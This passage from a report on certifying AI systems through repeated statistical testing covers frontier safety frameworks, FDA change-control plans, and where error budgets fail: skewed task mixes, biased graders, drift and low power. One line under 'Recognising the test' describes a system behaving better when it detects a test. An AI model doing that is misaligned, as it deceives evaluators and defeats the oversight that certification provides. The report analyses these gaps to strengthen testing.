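OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. In May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that internal evaluations and expert assessments had led the company to conclude that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its forthcoming Astra model. Acting on a danger the company "cannot rule out" means treating the model as dangerous until shown otherwise,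 but this kind of judgement has no calculated error rate.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, also starts from capability levels. *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the web page that introduces it, describes protocols for detecting when a model reaches these levels at any point in its life. Repeated testing follows the all-pass rule if the first warning triggers the safeguards, and the any-pass rule if a developer can retest after a warning and act on the first reassuring result. Like the 5% failure rate in the running example, a capability level defines the standard but not how often the test may be wrong.

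The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets companies file a plan for future changes to medical AI software. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, a company can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the 2024 edition, the FDA asks companies to fix acceptance criteria in advance and state how often they expect to update the software, and recommends including only a limited number of specific changes.

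Limiting the planned changes does not necessarily limit the number of attempts. A plan might list one change, such as retraining on new data, and the company might test many retrained versions before one met the criteria. The 2024 edition is firmer about amendments. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission, and the FDA generally expects to review changes to the plan itself. In 2022, Feng and colleagues described the usual approach as a statistical test of each modification on a new dataset, which limits the error of each test but not of the series.

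### Errors that every cohort shares

The proof behind the budget assumes that each look's test is valid for the claim. If every cohort has the same fault, each test can be wrong far more often than its level allows, and lowering the levels does not remove the fault.

**The error budget does not cover cohorts that misrepresent actual use.** A developer who draws tasks from the wrong mix will measure the wrong failure rate at every look. deVadoss simulated 500 deployments with eight kinds of task, each failing between 1% and 12% of the time. The developer declared the mix of tasks for the test and could favour the easy ones. Among the 421 deployments with a true failure rate above 5%, this freedom raised the average chance of certification from 0.2% to 46%. A penalty based on the difference between the declared mix and actual use brought the chance back to 0.2% when the penalty's weight was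 ten times the value of a certificate. Such a penalty requires someone who can observe actual use.

deVadoss also gives a limit on the error from a wrong mix. It is at most the share of work that differs between the test and actual use, multiplied by the gap between the highest and lowest failure rates. If a fifth of the work differs and the rates run from 1% to 12%, the true failure rate may be up to 2.2 points above the rate on the test mix.

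Testing a representative cohort can still miss a problem in a small group of tasks. Suppose a system fails 15% of the time on 1% of its tasks and 2% of the time on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 2.1%, and it has about an 85% chance of passing a 400-task test that allows up to 11 failures. A separate guarantee for the small group would need 312 tasks from that group. A developer who sampled from all tasks would have to draw about 31,200 to get that many.

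The error budget does not cover a biased grader. Suppose the grader misses one failure in four at every look. A system with a true failure rate of 5% then appears to fail 3.75% of the time. It passes each of the first three looks with probability 11% instead of 0.9%, and its chance of passing at least one of the four is about 43%. Larger cohorts make this worse because they measure the wrong rate more precisely. With 800 tasks and the same level of 0.0125, the system would pass a single look about 26% of the time.

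To correct for this bias, the custodian must learn how large it is, for example by having experts grade a random sample of the runs. If the custodian knew that the grader caught at least three in four failures, the pass mark at the first look would have to fall from 10 to 6. A system that really fails 2% of the time would then pass about 61% of the time instead of 82%. An estimate of the bias from a sample can also be wrong, so part of the error budget must cover that possibility.

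**Drift after testing.** Customers may start using the system for harder work, or an outside service it depends on may change. The test measures the candidate on the cohort's tasks, so its result becomes less relevant after such changes. The claim in the protocol therefore expires after six months.

Monitoring can detect some drift before then. deVadoss simulated runs of 2,000 tasks in which a system's failure rate started at 2% and rose halfway through. The monitor, which had its own 5% limit on false alarms, caught a rise to 20% every time, on average 55 tasks after the rise. It caught a rise to 8% in only 45% of runs, on average 490 tasks after the rise. A system can therefore drift well past the 5% standard for some time without triggering an alarm.

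**Recognising the test.** A system that behaves better when it recognises a test can pass every cohort and still fail too often in use.

**Low power.** The budget limits false releases but does not limit how often good systems fail the test. Under the protocol, a system with a 3% failure rate has only a 34% chance of passing the first look, and one with a 4% rate has a 7% chance. If the developer left both systems unchanged for all four looks, their chances of passing at least once would be 85% and 30%. Until a system passes, customers keep using the incumbent, which may be worse.

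With 800 tasks at the first look and a level of 0.0125, the pass mark is 26 failures, and the system with a 3% failure rate passes about 70% of the time. The developer has to decide before the first look whether that improvement is worth 400 more tasks.
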